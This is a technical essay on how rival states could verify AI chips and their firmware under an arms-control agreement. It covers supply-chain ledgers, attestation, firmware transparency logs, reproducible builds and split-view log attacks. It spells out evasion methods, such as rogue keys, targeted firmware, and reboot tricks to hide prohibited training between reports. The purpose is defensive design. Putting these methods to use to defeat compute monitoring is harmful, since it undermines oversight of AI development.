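In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to servers that it neither makes nor houses. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported the announcement on 8 June. The servers are in Google's data centres and combine NVIDIA's AI chips, Intel's processors and Google's Titan security chips. Apple now has to consider risks in other companies' manufacturing and deliveries.

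According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company maintains a "cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger" of all the Google Cloud hardware in its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) fleet to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple also requires the software attestation to trace back to at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. InfoQ (2026) reports that the ledger tracks every physical component separately. This could expose a replacement AI chip inside a familiar server, which a list of whole servers might miss.

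Apple does not appear to have offered outsiders a way to read this ledger. In its announcement, Apple promises that researchers will be able to inspect all the software binaries, use public research tools and access live servers in a research mode, but it does not mention the hardware records. Google Cloud says it worked with Apple on open-source software for the host machines so that others can inspect it, but this also concerns software.

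Apple's Ivan Krstić gave a talk on the system at an industry conference later in June, and Converge Digest summarized the talk. The summary lists binaries, research tools, documentation and transparency-log data among the things Apple publishes. It mentions the hardware inventories separately, as a supply-chain control. The transparency-log data is probably the existing software log.

Apple also promised more detail in an update to its PCC Security Guide later in 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' documents, captured a revised version on 7 July. In that capture, the contents page lists more than 40 topics, including hardware integrity and the transparency log, but none about Google Cloud or the hardware ledger. This may not be the promised update, and a later revision could cover both.

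Even as a private record, the ledger could protect Apple against a rogue key. Suppose a thief stole NVIDIA's signing key and used it to certify a key for an AI chip that doesn't exist. The certificate would pass the usual cryptographic checks, but no component in Apple's ledger would match it. If Apple requires a match before it admits a machine to the fleet, the thief couldn't use the rogue key to get a machine admitted. Apple hasn't explained whether this check is automatic.

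Apple writes its ledger and also wants the entries to be true. In an agreement on AI training, state B would be the natural party to record the chips in its own data centres, but it could list 5,000 imaginary chips, and an append-only ledger would keep the false entries. A ledger like Apple's is better suited to the case in which A shares an AI model with B's experts, because A could use it to list the inspected chips that may receive the decryption key.

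### Two roots of trust

The requirement for independent vendors could be more useful to rivals than the ledger. Suppose each of B's AI servers had to present two signed reports, one from the AI chip and one from a security chip made by a company in another country. If A's government could compel only the AI chip's vendor, it could no longer fake an entire server by ordering one false certificate, so B would face less risk from A's influence over that vendor.

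But the two reports must come from the same machine. B could buy 5,000 genuine security chips and install them in ordinary servers alongside its 5,000 rogue AI-chip keys. Each server would present one true report and one false one, both with valid signatures. To prevent this, the security chip would need a reliable way to identify the AI chip next to it, such as a protected connection that the factory sets up and inspectors examine.

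Apple says the rule applies to software attestation. Chips from two vendors may well be better than chips from one for establishing which software a real server is running, but they don't by themselves show that both chips are real.

### Which data centre is the machine in?

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach examine a related weakness in cloud computing. An attestation identifies the processor model and the software, but not the machine's location. Vendors assume the machine is in a trustworthy data centre. If it is elsewhere, its owner could try to extract the attestation key by monitoring the signals between the processor and its memory.

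They use the term "Proof of Cloud" for cryptographic evidence that an attesting machine belongs to a known data-centre operator. Intel's version is called Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE). As Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe it, it works like this:

1. The operator collects the identifiers of its machines as they pass through the supply chain.
2. When the operator installs a machine, the machine generates a Platform Instance Identity (PIID), which a factory reset can replace.
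3. The operator signs a token stating that this PIID is in its inventory.
4. The hardware automatically includes the PIID in every attestation.
5. The verifier checks that the PIID in the attestation matches the one in the token.

Their main objection is that a dishonest operator can remove an endorsed machine from the building. The token shows only that the operator claimed the machine at one moment, so the machine, which keeps its PIID, still passes the check from its new location until the token expires or the operator updates its inventory.

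A rogue key creates a further problem because its holder writes the reports and could copy an endorsed machine's PIID into them. If the token contained the machine's public key as well as its PIID, the verifier would detect that the report came from a different key, but it would still accept a report signed with a copy of the machine's own key.

In an agreement between A and B, the operator is B or a company under B's control, so A would learn very little from the operator's endorsement. A's inspectors could sign the tokens instead, after seeing each machine. But if B's million chips were in 125,000 eight-chip servers and the tokens lasted 30 days, the inspectors would have to visit more than 4,000 servers a day. One-year tokens would reduce this to about 340 a day, but a server could then be missing for months before its token expired. Random inspections would require far fewer people.

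Endorsements would be more useful to A in a public log. A reader could then spot a machine claimed by two operators, or endorsed by one operator at two sites. As with revocations, B could not backdate a logged withdrawal of an endorsement. The log would not reveal a machine that B had moved without changing its records.

### Tying the processor to its surroundings

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate method called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It combines the processor's attestation of a customer's virtual machine with a report from a Trusted Platform Module, which is either a physical security chip or a virtual version run by the cloud company. The company has certified the module's key. The attestation and the report include some of the same measurements, so the verifier can check whether they describe the same machine.

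An attacker might run the virtual machine in a private building and fetch genuine security-chip reports from a computer in a real data centre. According to Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, DCEA has four defences against this:

- The virtual machine contains a hash of the security chip's reporting key, which exposes a report from a different chip.
- The security chip releases certain secret keys only if its measurements are correct, so those keys can't be used on another machine.
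- A fresh nonce in each request prevents the attacker from replaying an old report.
- Time limits on simultaneous requests make it possible to notice a long detour between the two machines.

The time limits would not catch a short detour. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip to a machine 100 kilometres away adds at least one millisecond to a reply. The distance to a secret site across the street would add less than a microsecond, too little to distinguish from ordinary delays.

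When a company rents whole machines and controls their software, DCEA can also use Intel's Trusted Execution Technology to check the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. POE does not check the hypervisor. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach think POE may be enough when one company, or several bound by contract, owns and operates the machines, while DCEA suits parties that distrust each other. Both are affiliated with Flashbots, the company behind DCEA, so they are comparing their own design with a competing one. They acknowledge that DCEA is harder to integrate and that both methods rely on the provider's inventory.

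Both designs depend on the data-centre operator to keep its hardware physically secure and to issue certificates correctly. This matters more between rivals than in the cloud, because the operator is the party under suspicion. A would therefore have to give both tasks to inspectors.

A separate alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, keeps a registry of processor identifiers. A verifier that accepted only listed processors could reject a rogue key with an invented identifier, even if the vendor had certified the key. But nobody can tell from a list of identifiers whether the processors were examined properly, so the registry's value depends on how its keepers vet each entry. For A and B, every entry would need the inspection date and the inspectors' signatures. Even then, a processor could leave the building the day after its inspection, and a key copied from a listed processor would still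 work.

### Logging the authorities instead of the devices

Matter is a standard for smart-home devices such as light bulbs and door locks. Its Distributed Compliance Ledger covers the authorities that certify devices rather than the devices themselves. It needs few entries because there are far fewer authorities than devices.

A verifier that consults such a list of authorities can reject certificates from any authority not on it, which would help defend against the secret third authority that Intel's root key could create. But an approved authority, or a thief with its key, could certify 5,000 imaginary devices without adding an entry to the list. States A and B could use the list to decide whose certificates to watch, but they would still need a log of the certificates.

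### Certificates from the owner

The Open Compute Project, through which data-centre companies share hardware designs, describes a way for data-centre operators to depend less on vendors' certificates. The operator issues its own identity certificate for each device it owns, and verifiers check attestations against the operator's root key. This lets an operator use one procedure for chips from several vendors, and it protects verifiers if someone compromises a vendor's keys. Similarly, the TKey software lets a company's IT department provision the devices itself and give staff its own version of the checking tool.

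States A and B could issue such certificates jointly. When a shipment arrived, inspectors from both states would examine the chips and sign a certificate for each chip's public key. Both states' verifiers would then accept only these joint certificates, so they would reject any rogue certificate the vendor signed. The log would record what the inspectors had approved, and each state could check it against its own inspection notes. When the vendor writes the log, the states have no such independent record to check it against.

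The inspectors could not examine a million chips closely, so for most chips they would probably rely on the vendor's original certificate and a quick test. A rogue key that passed these checks on the day of delivery would receive a valid joint certificate. If the chips followed AMD's design, the two states would also have to issue new joint certificates after each firmware update that changed the keys.

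### Who writes, who reads and who checks

| System | What it records | Who writes the record | Who can read it | Who checks it | Rogue keys it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TKey log | A checksum of the vendor's statement about each device | Tillitis | Anyone, but without device identifiers | Tillitis and each device's owner | Keys that an intruder approved through Tillitis's server |
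| Apple's certificate ceremony | Checks and certificates for Apple's own servers | Three Apple teams | Apple and its auditor | Apple's toolkit, with a yearly audit | Keys certified on Apple's signing hardware outside a ceremony |
| Apple's ledger for Google Cloud | Every hardware component in the fleet | Apple | Apparently not outsiders | Apple | Keys that match no component in the fleet |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The identity of each endorsed machine | The data-centre operator | Verifiers that receive a token | Those verifiers | Keys whose reports contain an unendorsed identity |
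| Proof of Cloud registry | Processor identifiers | The alliance | Verifiers that consult it | Those verifiers | Keys with unlisted identifiers |

Apple's ledger for Google Cloud is the only one of these systems that clearly includes AI chips, but it covers only the NVIDIA chips that serve Apple's users. A rogue NVIDIA key used anywhere else would not appear in it. To find such a key, states A and B would need a record of every certificate NVIDIA had issued, and only NVIDIA could guarantee that the record was complete.

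## Logging firmware and its reference values

Even a complete record of chip certificates would not reveal targeted firmware, because such firmware runs on genuine chips with genuine keys. The signature on a build shows that the vendor approved it, but not whether the vendor gave it to everyone or only to state B.

A log of firmware can supply that information. The vendor has to enter each image it signs, or at least the image's hash, in a public list before chips or verifiers will accept it. Google's *Firmware Transparency*, a demonstration in working code, calls this property discoverability, meaning that the vendor, the devices and outside researchers all see the same list of published firmware. The vendor could still make a special build for B's chips, but state A would see an entry for it.

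The vendor could also use a public log to look for signatures it never meant to make. Google gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm whose makers signed it with the identity of the chip company Realtek. A company in that position may not know that someone has used its key, and it can't fully trust its own records if an intruder has been inside its network.

Firmware logs are small enough that A could have an engineer study every entry. If the vendor released new versions of four firmware components every month, the log would gain 48 entries a year, compared with a million for the first set of chip certificates.

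### Google's design and its attacker

Google's design has five roles. The publisher, which is the vendor, writes a manifest, a short file with the image's hash and some details of the release, then signs it and submits it to the log. Once the log includes the manifest, the publisher packs the image, the manifest, the inclusion proof and a checkpoint into an update. The device checks these before installing the update and again at every start. A monitor downloads each new entry and examines the firmware. According to Google's *Firmware Transparency demo design*, the vendor runs a monitor to look for releases it did not expect, and interested outsiders can run their own. A witness helps detect a log that shows different versions of itself to different parties.

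The demonstration then follows an attacker through four attempts to put malicious firmware on a device:

1. The attacker overwrites the firmware. At the next start, the device computes the hash, finds that it differs from the one in the manifest, and refuses to boot.
2. The attacker changes the hash in the manifest. The vendor's signature on the manifest is now invalid, so the device still refuses.
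3. The attacker signs the new manifest with the vendor's stolen key. Google compares this to the status quo, in which the attack would succeed. Here it fails because the inclusion proof does not lead to the root hash in the checkpoint.
4. The attacker breaks into the vendor's offices and publishes the malicious firmware in the log. The device will now accept it, but the monitor has already seen it.

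The demonstration's monitor finds the malware by searching each image for the text "H4x0r3d". Real malware is harder to recognize, but an honest vendor doesn't need such a marker because it knows which releases it made. If the vendor is complicit, monitors run by others have to find the fault by examining the firmware itself.

Google also considers insiders who don't use the signing key. An employee could alter the source code just before the vendor's computers build it, and the vendor would then sign the result as usual. The log can't prevent this, but the altered build is useless unless it is logged, so investigators can later work out exactly which releases the employee affected.

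### Who refuses unlogged firmware?

A log entry is only compulsory if somebody rejects firmware that lacks one. Google leaves this to the owners of its Pixel phones, who can use the log to confirm that a version is an official release before trusting it (Google, 2023). Few owners are likely to do so, and a phone with unlogged firmware will presumably start anyway.

In the *Firmware Transparency* design, the device itself rejects firmware that isn't in the log, so the check has to be somewhere an attacker can't change it. Google put it in the bootloader for the demonstration, but expects a real product to have it in the chip's read-only memory (ROM) or a similarly secure place. A vendor can't add the check to the ROM of chips it has already sold.

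Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published before the service began in 2024, describes a system in which the verifier enforces logging. A user's iPhone encrypts a request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in Apple's public log. A server can still run unlogged software, but it then can't read any requests. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues at Google (2024) describe a similar system for collecting data from phones, in which each phone can check that the server is running programs built from published source code. They assume no physical attacks on the server, which A couldn't assume about B's data centres.

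| | The chip refuses unlogged firmware | The verifier refuses unlogged measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time of the check | Every start | Whenever the chip sends a report |
| Chips already sold | Protected only if their ROM already includes the check | Protected if their reports contain firmware hashes |
| Unlogged firmware that runs between reports | Cannot start | May go unnoticed |
| What has to be honest | The code that makes the check | The code that measures the firmware |

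If A relies on its own verifier, the main weakness is the gap between reports. B could start 5,000 chips with a special build in the evening, run prohibited training overnight, and restart them with ordinary firmware before A sends its nonces in the morning. Chips that could run only logged firmware would prevent this. Alternatively, each chip could include in its next report the hash of every firmware build it had started with since the last one.

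B instead worries that the vendor might give it firmware that leaks B's AI models to A. B's engineers install the updates, so they can first check each image against the log, much as a careful Pixel owner would. Having the chip enforce this check would also protect B if one of those engineers were working for A.

The installer in Google's demonstration has a "force" override for devices that are new or that previously used a different log. If B's chips had such an option, B might be able to switch them to a log of its own. The vendor could instead load the first firmware at the factory and leave the option out, but then nobody could replace a log whose signing key had leaked. A and B could perhaps require both their signatures to switch logs.

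### Logged firmware can still be malicious

Google says that a log entry rules out a covert targeted attack but does not show that the firmware is good. The first claim needs qualifying, because firmware sent to every chip can still target some of them. A few lines of code could compare the chip's serial number with a hidden list and falsify the activity records only on 5,000 of B's chips. All million chips would report the same logged hash, and someone would have to read the firmware to find that code.

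The vendor could also control who receives which release. In *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain*, Kocaoğullar and colleagues (2024) describe an attacker who delays news of an update for certain internet addresses, so that some users get a good version and others a bad one, even though both are in the log. The researchers suggest watching for unusual release patterns and duplicate version numbers. Two states could simplify this monitoring by allowing only one image per version and chip model, and requiring every chip to install it within two weeks.

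Kocaoğullar and colleagues set out three conditions that a component must meet before openness can make it more trustworthy:

- **Reviewability.** An inspector can learn something about the component's security. Access to the source code is ideal, but the inspector may also need documentation, and can sometimes learn enough by running the finished program in a confined environment.
- **Certifiability.** The reviewer can publish a signed statement about the component, so that others know who reviewed what.
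- **Attestability.** A user can confirm that a particular machine is running the version that the reviewer examined.

Existing products often meet only some of these. According to Kocaoğullar and colleagues, auditors have reviewed Amazon's Nitro cloud servers and Amazon has published their findings, but the audits give no technical guarantee that the servers in use match the audited design. AMD has published source code for the firmware behind SEV-SNP, its system of encrypted virtual machines, but without even basic documentation. Kocaoğullar and colleagues credit Intel with extensive documentation and reproducible builds for the equivalent firmware, the TDX module.

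A firmware log mainly helps with the last two conditions. It gives reviewers a fixed hash to cite in signed statements, and gives verifiers a list of hashes to compare with a chip's report. It does not make the firmware easier to understand.

Kocaoğullar and colleagues leave hardware out of their framework. A design can be public, and reviewers can prove mathematical properties of it, but the researchers know of no scalable way to show that a physical chip matches its design. Factories can photograph components and inspectors can examine random samples, but neither gives the certainty of rebuilding a program and getting the same bits. Current attestation protocols also report on firmware and drivers, and offer little or no assurance about the silicon. For A and B, this means a chip with fully open firmware could still contain a hidden circuit.

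### Source code, rebuilding and review

Intel publishes the source code of its TDX module with instructions for a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file each time anyone follows them. Google used the code for a security review, which found that version 1.5 had 34,862 more lines than version 1.0 and concentrated on the new functions. *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* describes running six program analyzers, which search automatically for certain kinds of error, on the firmware. The work also exposed difficulties in applying these tools to firmware.

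Even so, on 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) announced high-severity vulnerabilities in some TDX modules that could let an attacker gain extra privileges or obtain secret information. A log would list a vulnerable module in the same way as a sound one.

AMD (2026) reported in February that its own staff and outside auditors had discovered several vulnerabilities in its server processors. One could let an attacker with high privileges switch on a debugging interface inside the chip and perhaps read or change protected data. In an agreement between rivals, B already has high privileges on its own machines, so A would care about such a flaw even if the vendor had introduced it by mistake. It would also be hard to tell whether the flaw was deliberate.

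Kocaoğullar and colleagues propose three levels of openness, which differ in who can review the source code. At the lowest, the vendor's own staff review the code and sign an endorsement of the finished image. The middle level adds outsiders whom the vendor allows to see the code, often in confidence. At the highest, the vendor publishes the code and anyone can review it. A and B would probably want at least the middle level, with experts from both states reading the code.

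Outside review takes time, which is a problem when the vendor needs to fix a vulnerability quickly. Kocaoğullar and colleagues suggest that the vendor could release the fix at once, with a signed promise that a reviewer will certify it by a stated date. This discourages bad releases, but malicious firmware could cause harm before that date. A and B might set a one-week deadline for certifying an urgent fix, and let experts review only the changed lines first.

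### One honest rebuilder

Reproducible builds make it possible for a single honest party to expose a substituted image. Suppose the vendor publishes clean source code but adds a backdoor before building the version it signs. The check would work as follows:

1. For each release, the vendor logs the image's hash, the hash of the source code, and the build instructions, including the exact compiler and settings.
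2. A university in a third country downloads the source code and confirms that its hash matches the log.
3. The university follows the instructions on its own computers and hashes the result.
4. If this hash differs from the one in the log, the university announces the mismatch.

Nobody has to trust the university's result, because anyone can repeat the build. The vendor therefore can't rely on most rebuilders being careless or friendly to avoid detection. If ten organizations each independently had a 30% chance of checking a given release, the probability that at least one would check it would be 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%.

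A mismatch could have an innocent cause, such as the vendor listing the wrong compiler version. The vendor should then be able to supply corrected instructions that produce the logged hash. The rebuilder must also leave the vendor's signature out of the comparison, since it doesn't have the key needed to recreate it. The log must include the source hash because the vendor could otherwise show different source code to different reviewers.

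A successful rebuild shows only that the image came from the published source. If the source contains a backdoor, every rebuilder will reproduce it, so somebody still has to read the code. A malicious compiler can also insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source, and every rebuilder who uses that compiler will get the same bad image. Kocaoğullar and colleagues recommend holding the build tools to the same standards of openness as the firmware.

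Reviewers who lack the means to build firmware can use a trusted builder, a service that compiles the code and signs a record of how it did so. Google's Oak project runs one on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and another on Google's cloud. Both builders would certify the same false build only if the two companies colluded or an attacker broke into both. A and B could each run a builder and accept an image only if both builders produced the same hash.

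### When the firmware is secret

AI chip vendors may refuse to publish their source code. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study of the security features in NVIDIA's AI chips, describes the underlying systems as complex and proprietary, and says the lack of transparency creates significant challenges. If a vendor also keeps the finished firmware image secret and logs only its hash, outsiders can neither rebuild the firmware nor review it.

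A would still learn how many images the vendor had approved and roughly when. But if the log had 48 routine entries and one for a special build, A could not pick it out from the entries alone, because all 49 would be strings of random-looking characters. The vendor could describe the extra one as a minor repair.

A can do better by comparing the hashes from B's chips with those from its own. If every chip of the same model has to run the same version, the hashes should match, and one that appears only in B's data centres would need an explanation. The vendor could avoid a mismatch by giving everyone the special build and hiding its target in the code, but A's engineers might then find the malicious code on their own chips. This would be harder if the vendor encrypted the firmware so that only the chip could decrypt it.

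The logged hash also helps the two states verify evidence later. They could require the vendor to place a sealed copy of every image in a vault that neither state could open alone. If A later suspected a release, both would open the vault, hash the copy and compare the result with the log. If the vendor had deposited a harmless substitute, its hash would not match. This check would help A establish what had happened, though perhaps years too late to prevent any harm.

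The vendor could publish the finished image without the source code, which is a middle option between full secrecy and open source. Experts can reverse-engineer the image, but this is slow and they may miss a well-hidden trick.

### Withdrawn and outdated versions

A simple log does not protect A against old firmware with known flaws. Suppose the vendor releases version 7, discovers a serious flaw, and replaces it with version 8. Version 7 stays in the log forever with a valid inclusion proof. If B reinstalls version 7 and exploits the flaw to falsify its reports, A's check against the log will still succeed.

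The vendor can log a withdrawal notice, and researchers can log warnings, but a verifier that doesn't hold the whole log can't tell whether it has seen all of them. B's computer could send it the inclusion proof for version 7 and omit the withdrawal notice. Logs do not support proofs that something is absent, as Google explains.

Google addresses this with a verifiable map, which gives every possible firmware hash a fixed place in a Merkle tree and stores all the notices about that firmware there. The places for unknown firmware are empty. A verifier that looks up version 7 receives the contents of its place and a short proof that works like an inclusion proof. If the place contains a withdrawal and two warnings, nobody can show the verifier just one of the warnings, because the computed root hash would not match the map's. The proof also shows when a place is empty.

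The verifier also has to know that the map was built correctly. Google's program builds the map entirely from the log, using public rules that always give the same result. Each map checkpoint includes the log checkpoint it was built from and the number of log entries it covers. Anyone with the log and enough computing power can therefore rebuild the map and compare root hashes. In the demonstration, the installation program can look up a new image in the map and reject it if a scanner has reported malware.

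A map can be out of date, so the verifier should demand one that covers a recent checkpoint. An empty place in the map means only that nobody has logged a complaint. If verifiers automatically acted on every warning by rejecting, A could disable B's chips by logging false warnings, so each verifier needs a policy about whose warnings it will act on.

The log gains 48 entries a year, so A's main verifier could keep all of it and search it directly, without a map. A map would be useful to a small inspection device or a chip that checks its neighbours.

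Another solution is to use endorsements that expire, which Kocaoğullar and colleagues describe. If each one lasted 30 days, the vendor could withdraw version 7 by not renewing its endorsement. Each endorsement applies to an image rather than a chip, so the vendor could not disable B's chips this way while A's identical chips kept working. But if the vendor went out of business, the firmware on every chip would lose its approval within 30 days.

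Intel currently manages outdated firmware without a log. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, when Intel repairs a component, it starts a recovery process that adds the latest version to those it considers secure. Verifiers then compare a machine's report with a reference that Intel has signed. Verifiers learn which versions Intel accepts, but not whether Intel has sent everyone the same reference.

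### Apple's software log

Apple's log for Private Cloud Compute is probably the closest working example of what A and B would need, since it covers the software of a large AI service and verifiers enforce it. Apple promised to log the measurements of all code that runs on the servers and to publish every production image, including the operating system and applications.

The measurements would be of little use if a server could load more code after reporting them. Apple's servers therefore run only code on a signed list. A security processor loads the list at startup, and nobody can change it while the server is running. Apple also left out the remote-access and debugging tools that data-centre staff normally use.

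Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that researchers can use to list the releases in this log, verify the log's consistency and download the files for each release. Researchers can also run the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple publishes only part of the source code, so they can't rebuild everything. But it provides two especially sensitive pieces of firmware unencrypted, which it had not done for any earlier platform.

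Apple must publish an image within 90 days of logging its hash, or when the relevant software updates become available, if that is sooner. A malicious release could therefore run for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it. Apple would still have to give researchers the image, and a missing image would be suspicious.

That delay is too long for an arms-control agreement. If a prohibited training run took four months, B could complete most of it before A received the firmware. Except for urgent repairs, A should refuse any measurement until its experts have the image.

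In June 2026, Apple said that it would apply the same rules to its new servers at Google, which contain NVIDIA's AI chips. Its transparency commitments cover every component "from firmware through the host and guest OS stacks to application code." Read literally, this includes the firmware on NVIDIA's chips, but Apple does not say so explicitly. It was phasing in the full set of protections during a summer preview. If the published files include NVIDIA's firmware, outsiders will be able to compare its hashes with those of the firmware on NVIDIA chips elsewhere.

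### ArmoredWitness

The ArmoredWitness, a plug-in device that acts as a witness for other people's logs, is a much smaller system with stricter rules. transparency.dev's undated post *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted custodians around the world hold 15 devices. The hardware design and software are open. The software builds reproducibly, its releases go into a firmware log, and the device verifies each stage of startup from the read-only memory onwards.

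A custodian can therefore read the code, rebuild it, find the release in the log and rely on the device to check what it loads. Few products allow all four. But the ArmoredWitness has a simple task and its makers wanted to show that openness works, whereas an AI chip vendor has far more code and many more secrets to protect.

The post also warns that witnesses can't tell whether a firmware log entry is legitimate, because they never examine what the entries contain. Fifteen honest witnesses could all sign a checkpoint that includes a malicious image.

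### What NVIDIA, AMD and Intel publish

As of October 2026, none of the three companies appears to put its reference values in a public transparency log. NVIDIA comes closest to having the necessary material in one place. Its Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service, which it describes as a "centralized repository" that it maintains itself, supplies signed files of reference values to verifiers. NVIDIA's overview of its attestation products lists the RIM service, a service that checks reports for customers, and a service that gives the status of certificates, but it doesn't list a log.

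A page on the IETF's wiki shows what the service returned in April 2025. A user could download a list of identifiers for graphics-chip drivers, startup firmware, network cards and switches, then request the file for each. The reply contained the file, its hash and the time of its last update, but no inclusion proof or checkpoint. NVIDIA's certificate for signing the files of one network card, the ConnectX-7, was valid for 15 years, until the end of 2039. Someone who stole the certificate's private key could sign false reference values for a long time if nobody noticed.

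According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the file for that card contains a version number for the format and four hashes, one for each stage of the card's startup firmware. NVIDIA offers the firmware images on the same download page, so a customer can at least get the image that goes with the hashes.

The situation is less clear for AI chips. On NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer asked *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* and whether anyone could reproduce them without querying the chip. According to the reply, the chip signs measurements of its startup firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, but NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the driver itself. If outsiders can't calculate the expected hashes from a published image, they have to rely on the ones NVIDIA provides.

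NVIDIA says that it collects internet addresses and information that uniquely identifies a customer's chip, to provide its attestation service and for security and troubleshooting. This information could be used to single out a customer, so a government could in principle order NVIDIA to send that customer a different file with a valid signature. If every file had to come with an inclusion proof, either the file would lack one and the customer could reject it, or the file would be visible in the log.

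Outsiders could build a partial substitute without NVIDIA's help. States A and B could each download the complete list every day, log the hash of every file, and compare the results. They would soon notice if NVIDIA changed a file or added a second one for the same version, but not if it sent a file only to someone else.

AMD's attestation reports identify its own firmware by version number, so AMD would have to add hashes to the reports, as well as publish a log of them, before a verifier could use the log. Intel is in a better position because outsiders can already rebuild the TDX module. Intel could log each release with the hash of its source code, and any outsider could check the entry by rebuilding the module.

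Cloud companies add their own firmware to customers' virtual machines. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* tells customers to take the measurement from the chip's report and download the file whose name includes it. That file contains Google's signed endorsement. A customer can then confirm that Google approved the firmware, but not that other customers have the same firmware.

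### Reference values that both rivals create

If neither state trusts the vendor's reference values, the two states could jointly create their own. With open firmware, this would extend the rebuilding procedure. Experts from A and B would review the source code, and each state would build it on its own computers. If the hashes matched, both states would sign the hash and add it to the log. Verifiers would then accept only hashes with both signatures, so the vendor could no longer approve a special build by itself.

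If the firmware is secret, experts from both states would have to review it in a shared room. The vendor could bring the source code on a computer with no network connection, and the experts could read it there, watch the build, and leave with only the signed hash. To trust the result, they would have to inspect the computer and the compiler as carefully as the code. The vendor would have to search the experts for hidden cameras.

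Each state could block a new version by refusing to sign. A might do so to preserve a flaw in B's chips that A's spies knew how to exploit. The agreement could let a repair take effect after ten days unless the objecting state pointed to specific lines of code, in which case a panel from third countries would settle the dispute. But a state that found a real backdoor might hesitate to reveal how it did so.

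Jointly created values also depend on chips measuring their firmware accurately. If the vendor's ROM program reported the approved hash regardless of what it loaded, A and B could agree on every line of the firmware and still be deceived. According to Baker and colleagues, developing highly vetted, open-source hardware designs for secure startup is an open research problem, and so is getting those designs into leading AI chips.

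## Making sure rival verifiers see the same log

Every use of a log described so far assumes that states A and B are reading the same list. The log's operator can break that assumption with a split view, in which it keeps two versions, signs checkpoints for both, and shows each state a different version.

### Two versions, both with valid proofs

Suppose a third country's government controls both the vendor and the log's operator, and wants to set the two rivals against each other. It orders the vendor to certify a rogue key under the identifier of a real chip in A's data centres, then uses the key to sign a report of prohibited training. B receives the report, finds the certificate in its version of the log and accuses A. A could disown the key by producing the real chip, but A's version of the log doesn't contain the certificate, so A concludes that B invented the evidence.

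In the eight-entry log described earlier, A's version would contain d0 to d7, and B's would have the rogue certificate, x, in place of d5:

A's version: d0, d1, d2, d3, d4, d5, d6, d7 → root8

B's version: d0, d1, d2, d3, d4, x, d6, d7 → root8*

The operator signs both roots. B's inclusion proof for x verifies against root8*, and A's proofs verify against root8. Consistency proofs also succeed, because entries have only been added to each version. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) points out that in the extreme case every reader could see a different log and still verify that it was append-only.

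Comparing the two checkpoints reveals the fraud. Both have size 8 and the operator's signature, but their roots differ. Any given list has only one root, so the operator must have signed two different lists. Anyone with the operator's public key can confirm this without seeing any certificates. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) describes a pair of inconsistent signed checkpoints as the only perfect evidence against a log.

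A and B can then find the disputed entry by comparing hashes from the top of the tree down. They agree on h0123 but not on h4567, so the difference is in the right half. They find x after two more comparisons. In a log of a million entries, they would need about 20 comparisons.

The checkpoints usually won't have the same size, because the states will receive them at different times. Suppose A's has six entries and B's has eight. The operator could use a consistency proof to show that A's six entries are the first six of B's eight. An operator that has shown the two states conflicting logs can't produce a valid proof, but it can claim that its server is down, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that it cheated.

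B doesn't need the operator's help if it has its own copy of the entries. It computes three hashes, h0123, h45* and h67, and combines them in two ways:

root8* = H(0x01, h0123, H(0x01, h45*, h67))

root6* = H(0x01, h0123, h45*)

The first result matches the root the operator signed for B, which shows that the hashes are right. The second is the root of B's version at six entries. If that root differs from the one in A's checkpoint, the operator signed two conflicting histories. The three hashes and two checkpoints are enough to convince an outsider of this.

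This evidence doesn't show who was responsible. Möller mentions operator mistakes and break-ins as possible causes of a split view. For example, an operator might restore an old backup and then add different entries.

The operator can never merge the two versions, because no consistency proof can connect them. If both states have saved their checkpoints, a single comparison will expose the split, even years later. At 200 bytes each, hourly checkpoints would take up less than two megabytes a year. An inspector who discards old checkpoints could be shown the false version once and the public version from then on, and would have no record of the difference.

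A state can easily make sure its own offices see the same log. In the fraud with 5,000 rogue keys, B would need A's inspectors to accept certificates that A's monitors never saw. A can prevent this by having its inspectors look up every certificate in A's own copy of the log, but the two rivals have no such shared copy.

### Gossip between readers

The most direct remedy is for readers to exchange checkpoints, which is called gossip. Chuat and colleagues designed what they believed were the first gossip protocols for Certificate Transparency. A browser would attach a checkpoint to its ordinary web requests, and the website would reply with one it had collected from other visitors. Each side would keep only the largest checkpoint it had seen, after verifying that it extended the earlier one. The smaller checkpoint could then be discarded because the larger one could reveal any conflict that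 it could.

In a second version of the protocol, each message contains two checkpoints and the consistency proof between them. This saves many requests to the log and makes it easier to assign blame. Logs sign checkpoints but not consistency proofs, so two conflicting checkpoints with valid signatures can only have come from the log, while an invalid proof that a website passes on by itself could be the fault of either the website or the log.

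The researchers simulated the protocols with real traffic data and built a prototype. They assumed that browsers and websites running the protocols would not remove or alter the gossip. They also wanted the protocols to work against a government that intercepts its citizens' connections and tries to stop anyone from reporting the interception.

Nordberg and colleagues proposed three channels in a draft for the IETF:

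- **Feedback to websites.** A browser saves the signed timestamps and certificates it receives from a website and returns them on a later visit. The website passes them on to auditors. If an attacker was impersonating the website, the real one should eventually receive the false certificate.
- **Pooling of checkpoints.** Websites collect checkpoints from visitors and hand them to other visitors, in the hope that some reach an auditor.
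- **A trusted auditor.** A browser sends everything directly to an auditor that the user trusts with this information.

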